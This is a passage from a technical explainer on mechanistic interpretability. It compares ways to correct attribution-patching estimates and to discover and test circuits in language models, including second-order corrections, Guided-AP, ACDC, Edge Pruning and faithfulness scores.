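$$\text{corrected effect} = \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

This does not require the whole Hessian, only its product with δ, known as a Hessian-vector product:

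1. Run a backward pass to get *g*, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply *g* by δ. The result is a single number, the ordinary attribution patching estimate.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to the activation. This gives *H*δ.
4. Multiply *H*δ by δ, halve the result and add it to the estimate.

In the sigmoid example, this only moves the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into *K* equal steps and measure the slope and the curvature afresh at each one. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks with the square of *K*:

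$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6K^2}$$

In the example, integrated gradients measures slopes at evenly spaced points that include the clean value, as EAP-IG does.

| Method | Backward passes | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.020 | 0.859 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 2 | −0.098 | 0.780 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 5 | −0.779 | 0.100 |
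| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 10 | −0.833 | 0.045 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 10 | −0.920 | 0.041 |
| Second-order correction, 10 steps | 20 | −0.888 | 0.010 |

Going from five steps to ten cuts the error to about a quarter, as the formula predicts. At ten backward passes, the two methods are about equally accurate.

A single correction step can also make an estimate worse. If *a* falls by 8 again, but from 2 to −6, the exact effect is still −0.878, and attribution patching now gives a close estimate of −0.840. But the curve bends sharply at 2, and the quadratic term applies that rate of bending to the whole change, so the corrected estimate is −3.40.

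#### Results on trained models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads. The table gives the percentage error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, measured as before. They applied integrated gradients to one head at a time and did not run it on the two largest models.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | 1 step | 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
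| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
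| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Factual recall | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

(The Greater-Than figure for Gemma-2-2B needs caution, since Zhang and Wang also note that Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task relies on.)

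On IOI, five steps remove most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles it. The estimates for factual recall hardly improve, even with ten-point integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but for IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or part of the remaining error is unrelated to curvature, for instance because the estimate and the exact run measure slightly different interventions. In the second case, adding more points would not reduce that part of the error.

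The correction improves the choice of heads. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranks L4H11 27th, although its exact effect ranks seventh. The correction moves it up to 12th and raises its estimate to 0.404, still only about half of its exact effect. The 26 heads with the highest corrected scores are also the 26 with the largest exact effects. On Greater-Than in the same model, the overlap between the estimated and exact top five rises from 70% to 83% with five steps, but only to about 73% with one step or with integrated gradients. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changes.

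#### The reliability score

Dividing the quadratic term by the first-order estimate gives a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta^\top g|}$$

A high score means an *unreliable* estimate, despite the score's name. The suggested threshold is 0.3, above which an estimate should be distrusted. L4H11 scores 1.32 and the sigmoid example scores 0.0785/0.0197, or about 4, so both are well above it. The score does not reliably indicate how large the error is. In the sigmoid example, the error is 44 times the estimate, even though the score is only about 4.

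Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and almost two thirds of those were false alarms.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components. For IOI in GPT-2 small, with a stricter threshold of 0.1, this achieved 97% of the gain from correcting every head with 28% of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, it reduced the median error by 10% to 30% in three other models. The median was bound to move little because only 7% to 19% of components changed.

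The saving of 72% is doubtful because the score contains δᵀ*H*δ, the same quantity that the correction adds. Computing the score for every head therefore already gives every one-step correction, so they may as well all be used. Flagging saves compute only if the flagged components then receive a method that needs more compute, such as a five-step correction.

#### Why an exact run is often cheaper

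A Hessian-vector product takes one forward and two backward passes, which is about as much compute as five forward passes. If each component needs its own product, patching the component takes less compute and gives an exact answer. The correction therefore saves compute only if one product covers every component in the model.

Zhang and Wang say that it can: take the product for all components together and read off each one's share. They report scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 5.8 seconds, which would be impossible with a separate product for each edge. But a component's share of the joint product is

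$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term is part of the effect of patching component *i* alone. The second comes from interactions between *i* and all the other components, which do not change when only *i* is patched.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper that shares two authors with the first, Zhang and colleagues compared the interactions between heads with each head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B on IOI. With 32 heads, the interactions were typically about 6 times as large as the curvature, and with all 1,152 heads they were 77 times as large. These ratios use the root sum of squares, so some interactions would cancel in the joint product. An accurate correction therefore needs a separate product for each component. On the same model, one product took about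 as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the researchers ran the measurements in batches and the products one at a time.

Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step correction for models of 8 billion parameters or more because integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. That estimate assumes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Measuring the exact effects by patching takes 1,024 forward passes, one for each head in the model, and Zhang and Wang must have had those effects to calculate the errors in their table.

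### Verifying the top and bounding the rest

Because exact runs take comparatively little compute, the natural next step is to verify the highest-ranked components by patching them one at a time. This doesn't show how large an effect the ranking might have missed. To find out, Kramár and colleagues patch many of the remaining components together.

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
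2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with the same small probability. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the effect.
3. Repeat with new subsets, and with new prompt pairs if there are several.
4. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.

$$\text{estimated effect of } n = \overline{\text{effect}}(\text{subsets with } n) - \overline{\text{effect}}(\text{subsets without } n)$$

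Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.42 on average for subsets that contain a certain neuron and by 0.40 on average for subsets that do not. The neuron's estimated effect is then −0.02. Every run provides evidence about every remaining component, so the number of runs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of components.

The differences are noisy, which limits how strong a conclusion the researcher can draw. Kramár and colleagues choose a size θ and test the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least θ, rather than the usual hypothesis that there is no effect. If they can reject an effect of at least θ for every remaining component at the 99% level, they conclude with 99% confidence that no missed effect is as large as θ. The smallest θ that passes this test is their upper bound on missed effects, and it gets smaller with more runs.

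They tried this on Pythia-12B in two cases. In the first, after a fairly small number of runs, the bound fell to the size of the largest effect the estimates had missed. The second used many prompt pairs, and the estimates had missed no large effect, so the bound kept falling as they added runs. Sampling draws a new prompt pair for each subset, so in this case it took much less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

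The method assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions, so keeping the subsets small reduces the error. The test also assumes that the measured effects are approximately normally distributed. The bound covers only the effect of patching a component alone, so removing two heads together could still have a large effect if each compensates for the loss of the other.

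### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Verification uses each exact run for only one component, but the run also shows how wrong that component's estimate was. These errors are largely systematic, so Guided-AP, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, can use them to correct the estimates for unmeasured components.

#### On a single prompt

For one prompt and a budget of 256 exact measurements, Guided-AP works as follows:

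1. Run attribution patching to get an estimate for every component.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups. Draw eight components at random from each and measure these 64 exactly.
3. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect to get its error, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the components with the largest estimates.
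5. Use the exact effect for all 256 measured components. For every other component, add the median error to its estimate.

Suppose five sampled errors are 0.009, 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.300. Adding their median, 0.011, to an unmeasured component's estimate of −0.050 changes it to −0.039. Adding their mean, which is 0.068 because of the one extreme error, would change the same estimate to +0.018. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tried.

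The sample of 64 uses up measurements that could have verified more of the top components. Zhang and colleagues write the net gain as

$$\text{reduction in total error} = H - E - C$$

*H* is the amount the best possible common shift would save, *E* is the amount lost by estimating that shift from a sample, and *C* is the amount the missing verifications would have saved. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting by the sample median achieved 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit, so *E* was small.

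The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP than with verification alone, given the same running time. In each comparison, the components were the MLP neurons of a single layer.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

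When the researchers recalculated the exact effects with a more precise readout and left the estimates unchanged, the gains fell to between 4% and 23%.

The random sample is essential because the components already being verified have unusually large estimates, and their errors are not typical. Using the median error of those components instead saves measurements, but shifting the remaining estimates by that median raised the error in eight of the nine settings and nearly doubled it for IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

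Zhang and colleagues also timed the other corrections on Gemma-2-9B, with each method correcting or measuring about 256 neurons. The table gives each method's total error as a percentage of the total effect, then its running time in seconds per layer.

| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
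| Verification | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| AtP* ranking and verification | 1.29%, 3.5 s | 1.72%, 2.7 s | 0.90%, 2.6 s |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 1.32%, 19 s | 1.76%, 19 s | 1.03%, 19 s |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31%, 147 s | 1.76%, 147 s | 0.92%, 146 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
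| Exact patching of every neuron | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. These timings depend on the implementation, but correction would have to be much faster to compete with exact patching.

All the errors in the table are small, and the average covers thousands of neurons that hardly matter to any circuit. Guided-AP adds the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured component, so it doesn't change how those components rank by signed score. It also can't fix the estimate for a component like L4H11, whose error is far larger than is typical. Both Guided-AP and plain verification found almost all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP is therefore most useful for estimating the sizes of many small effects, and less useful for deciding which components to keep.

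#### Across many prompts

Researchers often want a component's average effect over a whole dataset. To estimate this, Guided-AP takes exact measurements on a set of calibration prompts, averages each measured component's errors, and adds that average to the component's estimates on all later prompts. The later prompts require no exact runs.

Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each task, using the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the corrections on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, the error of the average effects fell by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so a few heads must account for most of the error. Using the same measurements directly as average effects was 6 to 15 times less accurate than using them to learn the errors, so having exact numbers does not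 fully explain the gain.

The correction worked less well on the other tasks. It showed no clear gain on subject–verb agreement, and it made the error 52% larger on IOI in Qwen2.5. This is probably because the method measures a head on the prompts where its estimate is large, and the errors on those prompts may not resemble the errors on the rest. A researcher cannot tell from the calibration data alone whether they do, so it would be prudent to measure a few heads on new prompts before trusting the correction.

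The calibration also has to save more computation than it uses. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues calculate that it reached this point after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. They also tried using the learned errors to decide which heads to verify on each new prompt. For an analysis of 1,000 prompts, verifying more heads instead was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and the learned choice was better in none. Many circuit studies would end before the learning saved any computation overall. Punzo and colleagues, for example, used 500 prompt pairs to look for the animacy circuit.

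### Matching the remedy to the budget

The first step is to calculate how long exact patching would take. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one on 100 prompt pairs takes 14,400 runs. At 100 runs a second, that is less than two and a half minutes, so no estimate is needed. For larger sets of components, the choice between exact patching and estimates depends mainly on how much compute the researcher has and what they want to know.

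| Situation | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| Whole layers, or few enough components to patch them all | Exact patching |
| A few passes per prompt, scoring layer outputs or the residual stream | RelP |
| A few passes per prompt, scoring queries and keys | Attribution patching with the recomputed softmax |
| One prompt pair, where missing a component would be costly | Full AtP*, then verification of the top components |
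| Many prompt pairs, with some budget for exact runs | Verification, then random subsets to bound the missed effects |
| Sizes of thousands of small effects on one prompt | Guided-AP with a random sample |
| Average effects over thousands of prompts | Guided-AP with calibration prompts, checked on new ones |

Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching gives a good enough first ranking of neurons over many prompt pairs, as long as the researcher scores each neuron after its activation function. When the prompt is long and every position counts separately, even whole layers can be too many to patch one at a time. For that case they suggest patching in blocks, where the researcher groups the components at random, patches each group in one run, and then examines the members of the groups with the largest effects.

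Second-order corrections are less broadly useful, but a researcher who has already computed them can use them to identify doubtful estimates and then check each one with an exact run. Exact scoring takes the most computation for edges. A joint product is a faster way to score them, but its scores include interactions, so they do not measure the effect of patching one edge. Those scores may still help to select a good circuit, because a circuit's faithfulness depends on how its parts work together, and accurate scores for single components do not guarantee it.

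## Turning component scores into a circuit

To turn a ranking of edges into a circuit, the researcher has to choose which edges to keep, and those edges have to connect the input to the logits. The choice can be wrong even when every score is exact, because scoring edges one at a time gives little information about how they work together.

### Selecting edges from a ranking

The simplest rule keeps every edge whose score is larger than some threshold τ. Another keeps the *n* edges with the highest scores, as Syed and colleagues do in EAP. Fixing *n* makes it easy to compare methods at the same circuit size. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges and aimed for a circuit that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

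Both rules can return disconnected fragments. Suppose the edge from the input to component B scores 0.9, but each of B's nine outgoing edges scores only 0.1. The edge from the input to component A scores 0.3, and the edge from A to the logits scores 0.5. A circuit made of the two highest-scoring edges contains only input→B and A→logits. No edge in this circuit carries B's output, and A receives no clean input, so no information gets from the input to the logits.

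Hanna and colleagues avoid some of these fragments with a greedy search that works backwards from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. List every edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with the component it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has *n* edges.

In the example, the search first adds A→logits and then input→A, which gives a connected circuit of two edges. However, it can't add input→B, the highest-scoring edge, until it has added one of B's weak outgoing edges.

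Every component in a greedy circuit has a path to the logits, but some may have no inputs and so carry no clean signal. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete components that lack inputs or outputs. Each deletion can leave other components without inputs or outputs, so they repeat this until no such components remain. This pruning left some EAP circuits for subject–verb agreement empty. Hanna and colleagues found greedy circuits more faithful than top-*n* circuits, but finding the best connected subgraph of a given size is probably intractable.

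The sign of the scores also matters. Suppose the helpful edges together add 5 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful edges scores 5. It performs the task better than the model but misrepresents how the model does it. Ranking edges by absolute score keeps large effects in both directions, so the circuit can include negative name movers.

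None of these rules can recover information that the scores lack. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact scores. On IOI with the logit difference, these circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. But on a task where the model must name an item's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and no circuit based on exact scores did as well. The EAP-IG circuit may perform well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the answer.

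### Why exact scores can miss both of two redundant parts

Suppose a model's output depends on two components, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If either component alone is enough, the output is min(1, *a* + *b*), an OR gate. If both are needed, the output is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), an AND gate.

| *a* | *b* | OR: min(1, *a* + *b*) | AND: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) |
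|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row. In the OR gate, corrupting either *a* or *b* alone doesn't change the output, so both have an exact effect of 0. A researcher who drops every edge with no effect drops both, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

Removing the components one at a time works better. Removing *a* doesn't change the output, but removing *b* as well would destroy it, so the researcher removes only *a*. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and it would have contained *a* instead of *b* if the researcher had tested *b* first.

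Denoising starts from the bottom row, where restoring either component raises the output from 0 to 1. Both components therefore get a score of 1 and enter the circuit. The results are reversed for the AND gate, where noising finds both components and denoising finds neither.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested three discovery methods on a one-layer transformer that computes the same OR gate from two attention heads. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, kept one head. Ranking the heads by gradients kept neither. A learned mask kept one head, along with several parts the gate doesn't use.

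EAP fails here as well, because the slope of min(1, *a* + *b*) is zero when both components are clean. EAP-IG avoids this because blending the prompts changes *a* and *b* together. If both rise in proportion to the blend, the five usual steps give them values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three, so each component scores −0.4. This is a wrong estimate of the exact effect, which is 0, but it is more useful for finding the circuit because it shows that both components matter. The same calculation gives each component of the AND gate a score of −0.6. This may partly explain why EAP-IG sometimes finds better circuits than exact scores do, though nobody has shown that it does so on real tasks.

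Requiring circuits to be small makes the loss of redundant parts worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the edges of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. Any search that rewards both faithfulness and small size will therefore discard the other edges of each OR gate, even if it finds the best circuit by those criteria.

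The same paper proposes searching in both directions and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find make separate contributions that add up. This takes about twice the computation of a single search. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, because a stricter search will miss some of the additive edges, and the comparison will then misclassify them as AND or OR edges.

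### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name mover heads of the IOI circuit are the best-known redundant components in a language model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them and the name movers as inputs to an OR gate. The backups take over when the name movers are ablated, which is an example of self-repair, where later parts of a model compensate for damage to earlier ones.

Even partial compensation can distort a ranking. Suppose a name mover adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 0.7 only when the name mover is removed. Removing the name mover then lowers the logit difference by 0.3, and removing the backup alone has no effect. A third head that adds 0.4 and has no backup will rank above both. With a threshold of 0.35, the circuit would contain only the third head, although removing the other two together would lower the logit difference by 1.0, more than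 twice the third head's effect.

Denoising doesn't necessarily find a backup head either. It inserts the head's activation from the clean run, when the name movers were working and the backup was doing little. The OR gate in the table is different because both its inputs are active on the clean prompt. A better test is to remove the name movers first and then measure the effects of the remaining heads, but this requires knowing which heads to remove. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is feasible, since it takes 10,296 runs for each prompt pair, but testing every pair of its edges takes about 528 million runs.

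More recent work suggests that redundancy extends well beyond these heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* found experimentally that OR gates typically connect several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates tend to connect paths that perform different functions the task needs. In 2026, Chen and colleagues found three edges in GPT-2 small that are harder to detect than either kind of gate. The model needs any two of the three to keep its accuracy on IOI, so noising one has no visible effect, and if all three are corrupted, restoring one shouldn't help either.

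A finished circuit can also show signs of missing backups. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, removed each edge of a circuit from the full model and, separately, from the circuit alone. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges that made no difference to the model made a small difference to the circuit. One would expect this if the model has backups for those edges and the circuit omits the backups. Likewise, in the OR gate, removing *b* from the whole model changes nothing, but removing it from a circuit that contains only *b* destroys the output.

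### Testing edges one after another with ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) measures each edge's effect after removing the edges already judged unimportant. It works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Start with the full graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first component and corrupt one of the edges leading into it, leaving all previously removed edges corrupted too.
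3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph. If it has risen by less than the threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue with the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

Every measurement is exact, but the search is greedy and never revisits an edge. Later removals may make a removed edge important, because its alternatives are gone, or make a kept edge unnecessary.

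The order in which heads are tested affects which circuit is found. Conmy and colleagues usually tested the heads in each layer from the highest number to the lowest. For a small model that continues repeated sequences, they got better circuits by testing from lowest to highest, even though heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer.

The threshold also has a large effect. For IOI with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all from the 26-head manual circuit, but missed the negative name movers. With τ = 0.00398, it returned a circuit of 443 edges that included the negative name movers but also many heads that the manual analysis had not identified. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. These heads work against the right answer, so removing them raises the logit difference, and the rule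 counts the removal as harmless.

The threshold τ also applies to each removal separately, so it doesn't limit the total increase in KL divergence. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005 all fall below a threshold of 0.01, but together they raise it by 5. The finished circuit therefore has to be tested as a whole, however small τ is.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC selected 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of them in the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in the manual circuit, so by this standard ACDC added no false edges but recovered only about a quarter of the true ones. Some of the edges it missed may not be needed, because the researchers had filled in the manual circuit with connections between whole groups of components.

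Each test requires a run of the model, so the search time depends on the number of edges. A search for the IOI circuit using 50 prompts, without separate query, key and value inputs, took eight minutes on one GPU. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run takes much longer.

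### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, considers all edges at once. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives each edge a mask, a number *z* between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edge's uncorrupted signal gets through:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big( z_{uv}\,\text{output}(u) + (1 - z_{uv})\,\text{output}'(u) \big)$$

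Here output(*u*) is what component *u* produces in the current run, and output′(*u*) is its stored output on the corrupted prompt. An edge is intact when its mask *z* is 1 and fully corrupted when *z* is 0. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence from the full model small, while a penalty reduces the number of edges kept. The masks include some randomness and tend towards 0 or 1. After training, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

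The method also gives each component a mask that can turn off all its outgoing edges at once. Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty getting small circuits without these masks.

The comparison of the method with ACDC and EAP used IOI sentences from 30 templates and circuits with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. Each cell shows the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the time on one GPU.

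| Examples used in the search | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 3.47, 21 seconds | 0.25, 46 minutes |
| 400 | 0.88, 11.3 hours | 3.66, 43 seconds | 0.22, 49 minutes |
| 100,000 | – | 3.78, 3.4 hours | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names would score 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better. More examples didn't help EAP, which is consistent with its errors being systematic. The comparison favours Edge Pruning in one respect, because it optimises the measure the researchers used to judge the circuits, though they judged them on new prompts. They did not include EAP-IG or greedy selection. Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template, where ACDC and EAP were competitive for larger circuits.

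Edge Pruning also found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The circuit has 1,041 edges, 0.03% of the total. It was 79% accurate and the full model was 82% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10% of prompts. The search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

A learned mask doesn't solve the redundancy problem. In the OR gate, the output with masks is min(1, *z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ), so any two masks that add up to 1 reproduce the model perfectly. The size penalty removes any excess over 1, and chance determines which component is kept. This is one reason repeated runs can return different circuits. The method is also approximate because a component may receive a mixture of clean and corrupted signals during the search that never occurs in the finished circuit, and rounding the masks can change the output. Gradient descent may also settle on a circuit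 that is good but not the best.

### Using estimates to narrow the search

Syed and colleagues combined fast estimates with exact tests by running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges that remained. On the docstring task, in which a small model completes Python documentation, the combination recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone. They recommend this order for future work, though they tested it on only one task in a four-layer model.

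The gain makes sense because ACDC can remove edges whose effects EAP overestimates. EAP also leaves ACDC far fewer edges to test. If EAP keeps 3,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, ACDC needs at most 3,000 runs for each prompt pair, less than a tenth as many as on the full graph.

But ACDC can't recover an edge that EAP has discarded. In the OR gate, EAP gives both components a score of 0, so it may remove both before ACDC starts, whereas ACDC alone would have kept one. The first pass should therefore keep many edges, and using EAP-IG or adding the edges that score highest under denoising would be safer. Bhaskar and colleagues also suggest a fast first pass for Edge Pruning, which would carry the same risk.

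*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses a similar first cut but replaces the search that follows with a trained policy, a small neural network that chooses which edges to remove. The aim is to learn once how to prune circuits, instead of starting again for every behaviour.

For each behaviour, the policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of a component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. After each removal, a run of GPT-2 small measures the circuit's faithfulness exactly. The policy gets a reward for shrinking the circuit and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Since each run measures the combined effect of a whole batch of removals, the policy can learn not to remove two edges together when removing either one alone would be harmless but removing both would not.

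Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours (four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion) and then applied it to seven others. The table compares its circuits with those of ACDC and greedy EAP-IG. Each cell gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's output matches the model's, and 0 is the score with every edge cut. The target faithfulness for ACDC and EAP-IG was 0.9.

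| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy EAP-IG | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |
| Country–capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

On eight of the ten behaviours compared, ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target. On acronym completion, greedy EAP-IG found a smaller circuit than ACDC, with 100 edges rather than 103. On country–capital, none of the thresholds Khadka tried produced an ACDC circuit with faithfulness above 0.72.

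The policy uses about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 19,900 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. At the average saving, it would have to be used on about 100 new behaviours to save as many passes as its training took. That estimate assumes no further training, but the results for the last three behaviours in the table come after training the policy further on each one. This took another 40,000 passes per behaviour, more than ACDC's whole search. Khadka accepts that the policy is not the best method by size or compute and presents it as evidence that pruning can be learned and transferred.

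The policy's choices also show that a good circuit can differ greatly from the set of edges with the highest individual scores. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept had scores too low for a top-*n* circuit of the same size. Deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, but that alone is weak evidence, because deleting a third of almost any circuit would do some harm. Stronger evidence is that the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as top-*n* circuits of the same size on nine of the ten behaviours, even before any further training on the new behaviours.

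The policy can still choose only from the initial 3,000 edges. Khadka had to leave out induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, because the candidate set contained no faithful circuit until it had about 16,000 edges, half of the model's total.

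## Testing a circuit with exact interventions

A circuit built from estimated scores is still a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher ablates every edge outside the circuit at once and checks whether the behaviour survives. This takes three runs of the model for each prompt pair:

1. Take prompt pairs that the search did not use. Run the full model on the clean prompts and record the average output measure, *b*.
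2. Run it on the corrupted prompts, record the average *b′*, and store every component's output.
3. Run it on the clean prompts again. Along the circuit's edges, each component receives the current output of earlier components. Along all other edges, it receives their stored corrupted output. Record the average *m*.

The faithfulness score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on clean prompts and −0.2 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 2.4. The score is (2.4 + 0.2)/(3.0 + 0.2) ≈ 0.81, so the circuit recovers 81% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. A circuit with every edge must score 1 and one with no edges must score 0, so scoring these two circuits is a quick way to check the code.

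How to interpret a middling faithfulness score depends on *b′*. In the IOI task, the corrupted prompt leaves the two names about equally likely, so *b′* is close to 0. In another task, the model should continue "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". Hanna and colleagues corrupt this prompt by replacing Tirana with Brasilia, which lowers the logit difference from 6.12 to −6.72 (*b′*). A circuit with no preference between Albania and Brazil would have a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of 6.72/12.84, or 0.52.

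Scores can exceed 1. If the circuit in the first example reached 3.5 instead of 2.4, it would score 1.16 because it would favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This usually happens when a circuit omits edges that work against that answer. A score above 1 misrepresents the model just as a score below 1 does, and the circuit can still get prompts wrong. Punzo and colleagues found a circuit in Llama 3.2 3B, for a version of their animacy task, that scored 1.54 on average but favoured the wrong answer on 5% of prompts, all of which the full model got right.

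When scores are averaged across prompts, overshoots can also cancel out shortfalls. If a circuit scores 0.1 on one prompt and 1.6 on another, the average is 0.85, which meets the threshold that Hanna and colleagues and Punzo and colleagues both use. But the circuit loses nearly all of the behaviour on the first prompt and exaggerates it on the second. Its average distance from 1 is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, whereas a faithful circuit's would be close to 0.

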